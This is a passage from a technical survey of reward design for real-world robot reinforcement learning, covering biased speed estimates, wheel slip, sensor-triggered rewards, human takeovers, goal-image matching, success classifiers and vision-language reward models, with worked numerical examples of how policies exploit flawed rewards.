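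The bias has to be similar for every gait. Otherwise the reward can favour a slower gait, as it favoured the slippery tiles in the earlier example.

In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) found the same low reading on the HoneyBadger, a 12 kg four-legged robot. They compared two speed estimates with the true speed. The estimate from the accelerometer alone worked well after calibration but drifted within a few seconds. Adding leg odometry prevented significant drift, but the combined estimate was consistently too low. They traced this to the program's assumption that all four feet were always on the ground, which it made because the robot had no contact sensors.

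In a trot, two planted feet push backward relative to the body while the other two swing forward. If both pairs move at 0.5 m/s relative to the body, the robot advances at 0.5 m/s, but the average velocity of the four feet is zero. Counting the swinging feet as planted therefore pulls the estimate towards zero. Hafner and colleagues' lowest-foot rule avoids this error as long as the swinging feet are higher than the planted ones.

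The HoneyBadger's reward combined the same speed band with penalties:

reward = max(band − 0.1 × (yaw rate)² − 10 × (tilt)² − 0.0003 × (torque)², 0)

A tilt of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) incurs a penalty of 0.9, so a dive would receive almost no reward even if the speed estimate were wrong. The reward is never negative, so the robot cannot gain by ending a run early. In simulation, the penalties halved the number of falls.

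Each forward-walking policy trained for 20,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes. One type of controller set the joint targets directly, while the other adjusted a built-in stepping rhythm.

| Place and controller | Top speed in evaluation (m/s) | Falls in training |
|---|---|---|
| Office, direct joint targets | 0.85 | 15 |
| Office, built-in rhythm | 0.30 | 38 |
| Office, direct joint targets with an older learning algorithm | 0.013 | 43 |
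| Cobblestones, direct joint targets | 0.25 | 19 |
| Cobblestones, built-in rhythm | 0.33 | 39 |

With the older algorithm, the robot jumped heavily with its front legs and gripped the floor poorly. The rewards for all three office policies included an estimated speed, so the estimate alone does not explain the failure.

The low reading caused more trouble when the robot had to walk in any direction. In simulation, Bohlinger and colleagues had helped the controller that used direct joint targets by adding new directions only once it reached 95% of the target speed in the current ones. On the real robot, the speed estimate was too noisy and drifted too much for this test. Even with a steady estimate, a robot walking at exactly the target speed would fail the test if the estimate was 10% too low. Without the gradual introduction of directions, the robot learned to stand still. The band may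 have contributed, since standing earns half the maximum reward whatever the target.

A narrow target turns a bias directly into a wrong speed. Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *SHOES*, put human shoes on a four-legged Unitree Go2 and adapted its existing policy in 30,000 steps, or ten minutes. Their main reward term depends on the squared error in speed:

reward = exp(−(speed error)² / σ²), with σ equal to 0.3 times the commanded speed but at least 0.05 m/s

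This term also penalised vertical movement. At a commanded speed of 0.3 m/s, level movement at that speed earns 1, movement at 0.25 m/s earns 0.73 and standing still earns almost nothing. If the speed reading were always 0.1 m/s too low, a robot moving correctly would earn only 0.29.

The narrow peak gave the robot a strong incentive to speed up. When commanded to walk backward at 0.3 m/s in shoes, it walked at 0.10 m/s before the adaptation and 0.25 m/s afterwards. When Tsuruhara and colleagues kept the posture and gait terms from the simulator in the reward, the robot tended to stand still or walk too cautiously. Their method also needs the robot's position, because a separate program steers the robot towards points inside a 3-by-2-metre area. A robot that cannot locate itself would need another way to stay within bounds.

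### Wheel slip and the shape of the reward

Suppose the line follower receives a reward proportional to the speed its wheel encoders indicate. It can drive at 0.2 m/s without slipping, or spin its wheels at 0.5 m/s with 70% slip. Spinning earns 2.5 times the reward, although it moves the robot at only 0.15 m/s.

A speed-band reward with a target of 0.2 m/s reverses this order. The last column uses the version in which the reward declines linearly above the band.

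| Behaviour | Wheel speed (m/s) | True speed (m/s) | Linear reward | Band reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives without slipping | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Spins fast, 70% slip | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Spins less fast, 70% slip | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pushes against a wall, 100% slip | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With the printed formula, spinning the wheels at 0.5 m/s gives a reward of only 0.25. In both versions, the band removes the incentive to keep spinning the wheels faster. This helps most when slip increases with wheel speed, because a robot that stays within the band may then hardly slip.

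Even with the band, a robot pushing against a wall can earn the full reward, because a wheel speed of 0.2 m/s earns it whether or not the robot advances. The robot might learn to push against the wall if driving risks losing the line. A narrower band would exclude the wheel speed of 0.4 m/s but would still reward turning the wheels at 0.2 m/s against a wall. An effort penalty could favour either driving or staying in place. Wheels that spin freely on ice may need less torque than wheels that move the robot, so the penalty could make spinning on ice more rewarding than driving.

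### Rewarding acceleration instead

An accelerometer on the body does not mistake spinning wheels or sliding feet for steady progress. Bohlinger and Peters use this in their reward for simulated humanoids, which contains no leg odometry. The program gradually raises a reference speed to the commanded 0.5 m/s and keeps its own speed estimate by adding up accelerations. From the gap between the two speeds, it computes a goal acceleration g, which grows if the gap persists. With a the measured acceleration, both smoothed over about a quarter of a second, the main reward is

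r_acc = a × (2g − a) / 0.75²

The limit on g is 0.75 m/s². The reward is highest when a equals g and zero when the robot does not accelerate, so standing still earns nothing from this term. But a robot walking at constant speed has an average acceleration of zero and would earn nothing either. A second term therefore rewards it for holding the reference speed:

r_hold = exp(−(estimated speed − reference speed)² / (0.25 × (commanded speed)²))

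Once the reference has reached 0.5 m/s, a robot standing still earns 0.018 from this term, far less than the 0.5 it would earn under the speed band. The full reward weights r_acc by 10 and r_hold by 5, and adds penalties for falling, turning, leaning and abrupt commands.

Both simulated humanoids learned to walk after 12 to 14 minutes of practice and reached 0.48 m/s. Each fell about 440 times while learning, which would be hard on a physical robot.

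With the small accelerometer bias considered earlier, r_hold for a robot standing still would gradually rise from 0.018 to 0.34 by the end of a 12-second episode, so the robot would be rewarded for not moving. Short episodes limit this error if the robot is known to start each one at rest, because the program can then reset the speed estimate to zero.

### Learned estimators in 2026

Several recent estimators use neural networks to reduce the errors that slip causes. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation*, first measured how strongly slip correlates with estimation error. They rated slip from 0 to 1 according to how fast a foot moved while it was supposed to be planted. This rating had a correlation of 0.68 with the Kalman filter's combined error in position, velocity and orientation, so it accounted for a little under half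 of the variation in that error.

Their network predicts a correction from recent slip ratings and filter estimates. They trained it mainly in simulation, where the true state is available, and then adjusted it with real walking data from flat ground and gravel. They compared it with three earlier methods, two of which also use neural networks. The table gives the average error over 5 m of travel for the best earlier method, then the new one.

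| Surface | Velocity error (m/s) | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 0.428 / 0.417 | 0.321 / 0.214 |
| Gravel | 0.302 / 0.165 | 0.700 / 0.048 |
| Slippery Teflon sheet | 0.422 / 0.423 | 0.506 / 0.260 |
| Stairs | 0.452 / 0.174 | 0.086 / 0.081 |
| Soft ground, absent from training | 0.565 / 0.325 | 0.539 / 0.314 |
| Whole indoor course | 0.684 / 0.683 | 0.455 / 0.051 |

The position estimate improved far more consistently than the velocity estimate. On Teflon, the new method halved the position error but did not reduce the velocity error, which is disappointing for a reward based on speed. The velocity estimate improved most on stairs. These averages also do not show whether the remaining errors are similar for all gaits, which determines whether the reward ranks the gaits correctly.

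During an outdoor walk of about 100 m on soft grass, the new method slightly underestimated the robot's forward distance. Lee and Kim attribute this to the feet repeatedly sinking and slipping. Slip can make an estimate too low or too high. If a planted foot slides forward at 0.1 m/s while the body advances at 0.4 m/s, the foot moves backward relative to the body at 0.3 m/s, so a program that assumes the foot is still underestimates the body's speed by a quarter.

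*Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026) describes a network that predicts body velocity from a history of joint readings. On one 53 m walk, the network's overall position error was 0.28 m, compared with 1.34 m for a leg-based Kalman filter. Its relative error, which compares movement over parts of the walk, was slightly higher than the filter's, at 1.51 m compared with 1.42 m. A designer choosing an estimator for a reward should look at its errors over short intervals, since these can be large even when the final position is accurate.

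A robot in training also changes its gait, so the estimator has to work on movements that its own training data may lack. *GAIT* (2026) reports that its network, trained only on trotting, had a lower error than an earlier network when the robot switched to bounding, a gait in which the front legs and the hind legs move as pairs. But a robot's flailing early in training differs from a trot much more than bounding does. Bohlinger and colleagues found that jerky early movements made even their conventional speed estimate inaccurate, and they smoothed the robot's commands partly for this reason.

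## Rewarding sensor events, human takeovers and matching images

A designer without a usable speed estimate can reward something that a sensor or a person registers directly, such as an arrival, a brighter light reading or a camera view that matches a photograph. Each of these signals can be wrong in two ways. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) call it a *false positive* when the robot receives a reward without having reached the goal, and a *false negative* when it reaches the goal but receives no reward.

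### Collision and distance sensors

The robot in *Problem and Setup*, a hobby project log, receives a penalty when its accelerometer registers a collision and zero reward otherwise. It drives at a fixed speed of about 40 cm/s, and the learning algorithm controls only the steering. After each collision it backs up and turns round, so it can practise largely unattended.

The fixed speed matters because a policy that could choose its speed could stop and earn zero on every step, which is the maximum reward. Even at a fixed speed, the robot can earn zero by circling on open floor, so the penalty trains it to avoid obstacles but does not reward it for going anywhere.

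An accelerometer can also miss a soft collision. A wall that stops this robot within 2 cm produces an average deceleration of 4 m/s², but a cushion that stops it over 20 cm produces only 0.4 m/s², the same as braking gently for one second. If the program misses the contact, it doesn't subtract the penalty or start the recovery, so the robot can keep pushing against the cushion.

The position of the sensors also matters, as in the anecdote about a Roomba that learned to drive backwards. The anecdote comes from a tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh. It reached Krakovna's (2018) list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, through a Tumblr blog, and forum posts have repeated it since. The original description is three sentences long and gives no reward values, training time or number of trials.

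Distance sensors can detect an arrival without contact. For *Training a real robot to play Puckworld with reinforcement learning* (2019), a hobbyist used infrared sensors that cost about a dollar each and trigger when something comes within an adjustable range of roughly 1 to 12 inches. At least one stopped working every day. When a sensor stops triggering, it produces false negatives, and the robot gets no reward for arriving. The robot would also be rewarded wherever it was if a sensor failed in the triggered position or an object such as a chair leg stayed within range.

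### Following a light or radio signal

In *Reinforcement Learning based positive phototaxis of mobile robot with minimal sensing*, a master's thesis from Turku, Wuoti (2026) tested whether a robot could find a lamp with a single light sensor and no knowledge of its own position. A rising light reading suggests that the robot is approaching the lamp. The robot alternated between an active phase, in which it drove along its current heading, and a passive phase, in which it looked for a new heading at random. Some bacteria find food in a similar way. The learning algorithm distinguished only four situations, based on whether the robot was active or passive and whether the light reading was rising. At each decision, it could force a change of phase or leave the change to chance.

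The reward was:

- in the passive phase, 0 if the reading had risen since the last decision and −2 otherwise
- in the active phase, half of a reward remembered from the passive phase

The second formula does not include the current light reading, so a robot driving away from the lamp receives the same active-phase reward as one driving towards it. The light affects the reward only through the passive phase.

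In the first simulations, the light reading also depended on how directly the robot faced the lamp, which a real sensor reading does not capture by itself. With this factor, the robot in every run spent at least 88.8% of its time within a metre of the lamp after first getting that close. Without it, the figure fell to 30% in one run. To address this on the physical robot, Wuoti mounted the sensor at the front, about 14 cm from the centre. When the robot turns around to face the lamp, the sensor moves about 28 cm closer to the light, so the reading changes with the heading.

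The physical robot drove in a 6 m by 6 m arena. In all the runs that Wuoti presents, it came within 10 cm of the brightest point and then spent more than 80% of its time within a metre of that point. These runs began near the lamp's beam, and Wuoti chose them from one of many days of testing as a proof of concept. Wuoti cites the robot's being least likely to force a change of phase when it faced the lamp as evidence of learning, but concedes that a purely reactive rule might also follow the gradient.

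A robot could earn this reward wrongly mainly by finding another bright place. Wuoti notes that the algorithm cannot tell a local peak in brightness from the intended one and would leave a local peak only by chance. The robot could therefore stay in a sunlit patch of floor instead of reaching the lamp. The sensor's readings also jumped even when the robot stood still. If a designer gave 1 for every rise and 0 for every fall, a motionless robot would earn about 0.5 per step from this noise alone. Rewarding the signed change in brightness avoids this, just as rewarding signed changes does with noisy position fixes.

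A radio beacon on a charging station can replace the lamp. In open space, its signal strength rises by 6 decibels each time the robot halves its distance. Indoors, reflections from walls create other peaks, and the robot may settle at one of those instead of at the beacon.

### Driving until a person takes over

A person walking behind a robot knows where it is even if the robot cannot sense its own position. When the person takes over the controls, the training program receives some of that information.

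In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used human takeovers to train a full-sized electric car to stay in its lane on a 250 m stretch of private road. The policy received a camera image, the speed and the steering angle. The reward was the car's forward speed, and the run ended when the safety driver took over, so the return reflected the distance driven without help. The table gives the best result for each policy.

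| Policy | Training | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random steering and speed | none | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | 22.7 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 runs, 37 minutes | 143.2 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 runs, 15 minutes | whole route without a takeover |

Some takeovers had nothing to do with the driving, for example when another car needed the road. Kendall and colleagues added an "undo" command that deleted such a run and restored the policy to its earlier state.

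They also name two weaknesses. The car may learn to avoid hard manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, because that avoids takeovers. It also has fewer takeovers to learn from as its driving improves. The discount factor of 0.9 creates a third weakness, because a takeover 20 steps ahead lowers the return of a car at constant speed by only 12%. Mistakes that lead to a takeover more than 20 steps later therefore have little effect on what the car learns.

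Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, used human takeovers to train a small wheeled robot to drive on pavements. They collected 17.4 km of driving with 1,926 takeovers. A person took over when the robot hit something or strayed into a street or driveway. A neural network learned to predict, from a camera image and a planned series of steering commands, how likely a takeover was at each step. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest total predicted likelihood. On 2.3 km of new pavement it averaged 87.5 m between takeovers, compared with 13.4 m for a policy that imitated the recorded driving and 2.0 m for a version of Kendall and colleagues' method. The comparison with Kendall and colleagues' method is weak because Kahn and colleagues had no access to the original code and trained their version on recorded data, whereas Kendall and colleagues' car had learned from its own driving.

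At 87.5 m per takeover, another 17.4 km would yield only about 200 takeovers, so the training signal becomes sparser. The remaining takeovers are still useful. After further training on 1.3 km of new pavement, the robot's average distance between takeovers on that same stretch rose from 101 m to 218 m. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the driver of a real car took over often during the first 10,000 training steps, but by 80,000 steps the car completed its route unaided.

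A robot that cannot measure its speed could earn 1 point per step until someone takes over. Standing still would then earn the most, unless the supervisor also took over when nothing was happening, which people seem to do. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The arm's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they did not. Takeovers instead followed periods in which progress had stalled or reversed.

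This makes it hard to decide which steps to penalise. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives a negative reward at the start of a takeover. If the trouble began 30 steps earlier, a penalty of 1 is discounted to 0.74 at that point with γ = 0.99, but to only 0.04 with γ = 0.9. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last step. It also limits the number of penalised takeovers per run so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

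The timing of the penalty can affect success considerably. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot erasing a whiteboard succeeded 65% of the time when the penalty came after the operator had finished adjusting to the robot's position. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success to 50%, with all other settings unchanged. Supervisors are also inconsistent, so *GAINS* (2026) learns a range of possible returns for each action and favors actions whose bad outcomes are least bad.

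Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus to every step under human control, rather than penalising takeovers, to steer the robot towards what people show it. With an ordinary value function, this bonus would also reinforce the mistakes that lead to takeovers. At 0.1 per step, a takeover lasting 20 steps would be worth about 1.8, more than a reward of 1 for completing the task. Their method therefore estimates what follows each action with a second value function that excludes the bonus, which confines the bonus to the human's own steps. When four people supervised simulated arms, the method beat all five alternatives, and RLIF did not learn within the allotted practice.

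That method still needs a separate reward for success. So does *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which gives a reward of 10 for completing a task and −0.05 for every other step, and uses takeovers only as extra data. A robot that cannot sense its goal has no such reward. Most of the recent work on takeovers also concerns robot arms and hands, so its lessons about timing apply to mobile robots only by analogy.

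### Matching a goal image

A designer can also define a goal by photographing the view from it and rewarding the robot when its camera image matches. The simplest score is the share of pixels that agree. If the charging station fills 10% of the photograph and the rest is grey wall and floor, a robot facing any similar stretch of grey wall scores about 90%, so a loose threshold would reward it in the wrong place. With a stricter threshold, a slight change in lighting may cause the program to reject the right place.

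Lin and colleagues tested whether false positive or false negative rewards do more harm. A simulated arm had to move its gripper to a target position, and the true reward was positive within a small distance of the target and negative elsewhere. In one version, the program randomly changed negative rewards to positive with a fixed probability. In the other, it changed positive rewards to negative. The arm still learned when a very large share of the positive rewards were changed to negative, but its performance fell sharply as false positives became more common.

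One likely reason is that a robot in training spends most of its time away from the goal. Suppose it is at the goal on 10 of 1,000 steps. If 10% of the negative rewards become positive, the robot receives 99 false positive rewards and 10 genuine ones, so 91% of its positive rewards are false. If instead 90% of the positive rewards become negative, it receives only one positive reward, which is genuine.

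With unlimited data, random false positives and false negatives would do equal harm. If the reward is 1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, a 10% rate of either error narrows the average gap from 2 to 1.8. Neither error changes which place is best in runs of fixed length. The asymmetry in the experiment therefore comes from learning with limited data.

Lin and colleagues concluded that a reward should have no false positives, even if that means many false negatives. They chose the strictest possible rule, which gives 1 if the camera image is identical to the goal image and −1 otherwise. Two real camera images are practically never identical, so a robot following this rule directly would never receive a positive reward.

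They solve this by *relabelling* goals. The robot's motion does not depend on which goal the program had in mind, so a recorded step is also a valid example for any other goal. Each time the algorithm reuses a recorded step, it does one of three things:

- With probability 0.45, it replaces the goal with the image that the robot obtained on that very step. The match is exact, so the reward is 1.
- With probability 0.45, it replaces the goal with an image from later in the same run. The reward is almost always −1.
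- With probability 0.1, it keeps the original goal, again almost always with a reward of −1.

These proportions keep positive and negative examples roughly balanced. A filter then removes probable false negatives. With γ = 0.98, a robot that stays at its goal forever has a return of 50, while one that first receives a genuine −1 has a return of at most −1 + 0.98 × 50 = 48. The algorithm discards any step with a reward of −1 and an estimated return above 49, because the robot was probably already close enough to the goal.

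The best policy for the exact-match reward reaches an acceptable position within t₁ + d steps, where t₁ is the fewest steps in which the robot can reach any acceptable position and d is the most steps it ever needs between two acceptable positions. The robot could go to the nearest acceptable position and from there to the exact goal in at most t₁ + d steps. The best policy takes the fastest route to the exact goal, so it cannot take longer. If t₁ is 20 and d is 3, the delay is at most 3 steps, or 15%. This bound applies to a fully trained policy and does not limit how long training takes.

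In three simulated tasks with colour and depth images, the exact-match method performed almost as well as a reward based on the true state. In the hardest task, an arm had three pushes to bring a 15-link rope into a given shape, and only these two approaches reached reasonable accuracy. Three rewards based on learned image similarity failed because the arm found positions that scored highly but were not the goal.

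Lin and colleagues also trained a physical Sawyer arm to reach positions shown in goal images, and counted a run as successful if the gripper ended within 10 cm of the goal. The arm ended about as far from the goal as one trained on its true position. Without balancing and filtering, the exact-match reward did much worse, and training eventually diverged. Each experiment used only two random seeds, so small differences between the methods mean little.

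A mobile robot may not get the same protection from false positives. The argument assumes that each image can come from only one state, which is reasonable for a camera that has the arm in view. But a robot in a building with two identical corridors can get nearly the same image in both, so even a perfect match would not show which corridor it was in.

### Errors that recur in the same place

Errors in real sensors are seldom random. *my robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of sunshine* (2021) describes a cleaner that stopped in a patch of sunlight with a fault in its cliff sensor, which is supposed to detect drops such as stairs. It would not restart there, but ran again after being nudged into the shade. The owner saw this happen several times, and also saw the cleaner follow a shadow as if it were a wall.

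Suppose a detector for the charging station is right at 99% of test positions, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step with a detection. The station is 40 steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the errors are false positives scattered at random, they add little reward anywhere. But if they all occur in one sunlit spot five steps away, the robot can collect a reward there on every step.

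| Behaviour | True return | Computed return, random errors | Computed return, errors in one spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the station and stays | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Drives to the sunlit spot and stays | 0 | 1.0 | 95.1 |

In the last column, training favours the sunlit spot, so more practice makes the robot better at reaching the wrong place. Once the robot has learned to stay there, the detector is wrong on nearly every step, although its accuracy across the room is still 99%.

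A recurring false negative usually does less damage. If the detector fails on the left side of the station, the robot can still learn to park on the right.

Ending the run at the first detection does not remove the incentive, because the sunlit spot would then be worth 0.95 and the station 0.67. Requiring three detections in a row does not remove it either. This cuts independent random errors from one in a hundred to one in a million, but the sunlit spot meets the requirement every time. The patch of sunlight also moves during the day, so a designer who checks the whole room at nine in the morning may find no fault in the place where the robot will collect rewards at noon.

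## Building a reward from examples, labels or vision-language models

A person can often recognise success in an image when a pixel-by-pixel comparison with a goal photograph fails. To build a learned reward, the designer collects such judgements, or examples of success, and trains a model on them to recognise success. As with takeovers, most of the evidence comes from robot arms and applies to a lost mobile robot only by analogy.

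### Success classifiers

A *success classifier* estimates the probability p that an image shows the finished task. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the basic method. The designer labels images as successes or failures and trains the classifier on them. During practice the robot then receives

reward = log p(success | image)

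The reward is −6.9 when p is 0.001, −2.3 when p is 0.1 and −0.1 when p is 0.9. Because p often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, the reward can guide the robot before it arrives.

A fixed classifier is easy to exploit because it was trained on a limited set of images, and reinforcement learning steers the robot towards any other image with a high p. Suppose a designer trains a classifier on photographs taken at a charging station and in the hall around it. If a white radiator in the next room scores 0.9, the robot may learn to park in front of it. To rule this out in advance, the designer would need failure images from everywhere the robot could go.

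VICE (variational inverse control with events), which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, labels the images from the robot's own practice as failures, retrains the classifier and repeats. After the robot has spent some time at the radiator, the radiator's score falls. *SERL* (2024), which describes a software suite for robot learning, compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them.

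Some of the images labelled as failures are really successes. If the program trains on equal numbers of goal images and robot images, the best possible classifier outputs

p = g / (g + q)

where g is the share of goal images that look like the current one and q is the share of robot images that do. At the radiator g is 0, so p falls to 0. If the robot spends all its time at the charging station, q equals g there and p is 0.5. The reward for success drops to −0.7, but no other place earns more. This method cannot separate the two identical corridors mentioned earlier, because g and q are the same in both.

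*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used VICE to train a physical three-fingered hand whose only sensor was a camera. The hand had to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target angle, or slide beads on a rod to within 2 cm of their target positions. The researchers collected 200 goal images for each task in under an hour, whereas earlier image-based work with VICE had used about 50,000. They took the failure images from the robot's stored experience, then left the hand to practise unattended.

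Nobody reset the valve or the beads between attempts. In simulation without resets, a robot that reached the goal tended to stay there, so it scored well in training but failed when a test started elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues therefore alternated the task policy with a second policy that earned reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. With both policies, the physical hand learned one task in about 5 hours and the other in about 17, and succeeded from nearly every starting position. The learned reward also slowed learning. In a simulated task where the policy received the object's true position and the program reset each attempt, training took about 700,000 steps with the classifier and 200,000 with the true reward.

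A classifier can also be too accurate to be useful. If it gives every image short of the goal almost the same very low p, the robot cannot tell which actions bring it closer. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) describes this problem and deliberately blurs the classifier's boundary by blending training images and randomly cropping and shifting them.

Singh and colleagues have a person label some of the images during training. At intervals, the program shows the person the image with the highest p since the last query, and the person says whether it shows a success. This worked better than asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, because only high-scoring images can produce false positive rewards, and the policy is already learning to reach them. With 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers per run and one to four hours of practice, a physical arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster,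 drape a cloth over an object and put a book on a shelf.

### Comparisons between attempts

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give either one a score. The usual way to turn such judgements into a reward is to assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model gives to the two attempts. If A's total is higher by 2, the formula predicts that people prefer A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

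Comparisons between attempts of equal length do not determine the reward's constant offset. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step changes neither the difference between the attempts' total rewards nor the prediction. In the earlier corridor task, an offset of that size made staying away from the goal more rewarding than reaching it. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping all runs the same length or by fixing the reward of a known situation, such as standing still, at zero.

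The number of human comparisons needed to learn a reward varies widely. Singh and colleagues note that an earlier method needed about a thousand human answers and tens of millions of steps, even in simulation, and that early attempts are hard to compare because they may all be equally bad. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) reduces the work by having a language model propose candidate reward functions for a four-legged robot's gait, which a person then compares. With as few as four queries, the mean squared error against a known reward was 0.223. It was 0.455 for comparisons alone and 0.821 for the language model alone.

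A person watching a robot can see whether it is moving, so human comparisons can contain information that the robot's sensors lack. The reward model can use that information only if its own input reflects it. A model that receives only the line follower's brightness readings and commands cannot distinguish a rolling robot from a stuck one, however many comparisons people make.

### One score for a whole attempt

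A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and usually produces text. Given a video of an attempt and an instruction such as "open the drawer", it can return a score, so the designer does not need to train a new classifier for each task.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which give a model few examples of failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, turned successful demonstrations into examples of failure in two ways. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They cut other videos short, so that the robot completed only part of the task. They also used RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures with human scores.

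The researchers trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples to score each attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose this scale after tests in simulation, where policies learned faster from progress scores than from yes-or-no labels.

On 2,831 test attempts that people had checked, the larger model's score was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and GPT-5 by 0.81, though OpenAI has since replaced both. The smaller model's error was 0.85, which rose to 1.45 without the artificial failures.

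Lee and colleagues then used three rewards to improve an existing policy on a physical arm. The human gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
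| Human | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and the human could be partly due to chance, but the gain over the original policy is too large for that.

### Progress at every frame

A single score at the end does not show which part of an attempt went well. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that scores every frame. Their dataset has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people, including many failures. The model has three outputs:

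- progress from 0 to 1 at each frame
- the probability at each frame that the task is complete
- when it receives two videos, which of them does the task better

A successful demonstration of T frames can be labeled without human work by setting the progress at frame t to t / T. This treats time as progress, so if a demonstrator pauses for two seconds in a ten-second video, the label still rises by 0.2 during the pause. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses these time labels to set the scale and adds comparisons between moments of the same attempt, based on events in the task.

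A failed attempt has no obvious progress labels, so Liang and colleagues added comparisons. The program can pair a failure with a success at the same task without a label for how far the failed attempt got. It also pairs videos of different tasks, and pairs a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards.

One test measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons gave 0.54, and adding real failures gave 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means the model puts 82% of pairs of attempts in the right order. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50.

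On a physical arm, Robometer's reward raised the success rate of the general-purpose policy π₀ from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward's reward, success was lower, at 55%, partly because the reward often gave the highest score for handling the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer's reward raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's did not improve it.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) trains separate models to compare two moments, estimate progress and judge whether the task is complete. Each model outputs its answer as text, which a simple program converts into a number.

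### Learning from a random start

RoboReward and Robometer both improved policies that already succeeded some of the time. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the robot starts with random actions and has no demonstrations or other reward.

Their 8-billion-parameter model receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and then gives a progress value p between −100 and 100. The reward is

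r = ψ × clip(p, −c, c)

The clip function limits p to the range from −c to c, and ψ scales the result. With ψ = 0.01 and c = 100, a p of 60 gives a reward of 0.6, and a p of −20 gives −0.2.

This formula rewards the current level of progress, not the change since the last step. A robot that stays at 60 earns 0.6 on every step. If the run ended on success, staying there could earn more than finishing. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward would be 6 for staying at 60 forever and 1 for finishing at once. Fixed-length runs avoid this as long as the robot keeps earning reward after it finishes the task.

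Schroeder and colleagues made failed attempts differently for simulated and real videos:

- **Simulated videos:** the program inserts random actions into a demonstration. The attempt then either ends or returns to a later point of the demonstration. Failures cover every stage of a task about equally, from never approaching an object to dropping it just before the end.
- **Real videos:** the program replays short segments backwards, so that an object appears to move away from its goal.

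For real videos, the progress labels come from time, as in Robometer. For simulated ones they come from the simulator's true distances:

y = (1 − β) × (gripper to object) + β × (object to goal)

progress = (largest y − current y) / (largest y − smallest y)

The constant β balances the two distances for each task. The reward model uses the simulator's privileged information only during training, so it can then score robots that lack it. A designer could make a reward for a lost mobile robot the same way, by labelling simulated onboard video with the robot's true distance to its goal. However, SOLE-R1's progress videos show manipulation tasks.

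The robots learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks, counting a task as learned if the final policy succeeded at least half the time. They learned 7 with GPT-5 as the reward and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. With Robometer, RoboReward and the older model ReWiND, they exceeded 40% success on four tasks in one simulator and stayed near zero elsewhere. This does not contradict Robometer's own results, because a policy that starts at 20% success produces attempts that resemble the training videos, whereas random actions put the arm and objects into positions that few videos contain.

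The total of 24 is less impressive because a run counted as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment, even if it then undid its work. Each of the six tasks on a physical arm also had only one training run, so those results do not show how much success varies between runs. The simulated results average three training runs with different random seeds.

Schroeder and colleagues also divided the failures into two types by comparing the model's highest progress estimates with true success. A failure is *hacked* if the estimates are high but true success is low, and *signal-limited* if both are low because the reward is too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were hacked, while SOLE-R1's were more often signal-limited. Training SOLE-R1 without the written explanations made the reward flatter. Training it without the random-action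 failures made hacking more common, even though the reversed videos remained in the training data.

### A probability of success

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a 27-billion-parameter model that only judges whether an attempt succeeded. It receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and, if available, the last frame from each other camera. It then compares its scores for the words "true" and "false":

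P(success) = exp(z_true / 0.9) / (exp(z_true / 0.9) + exp(z_false / 0.9))

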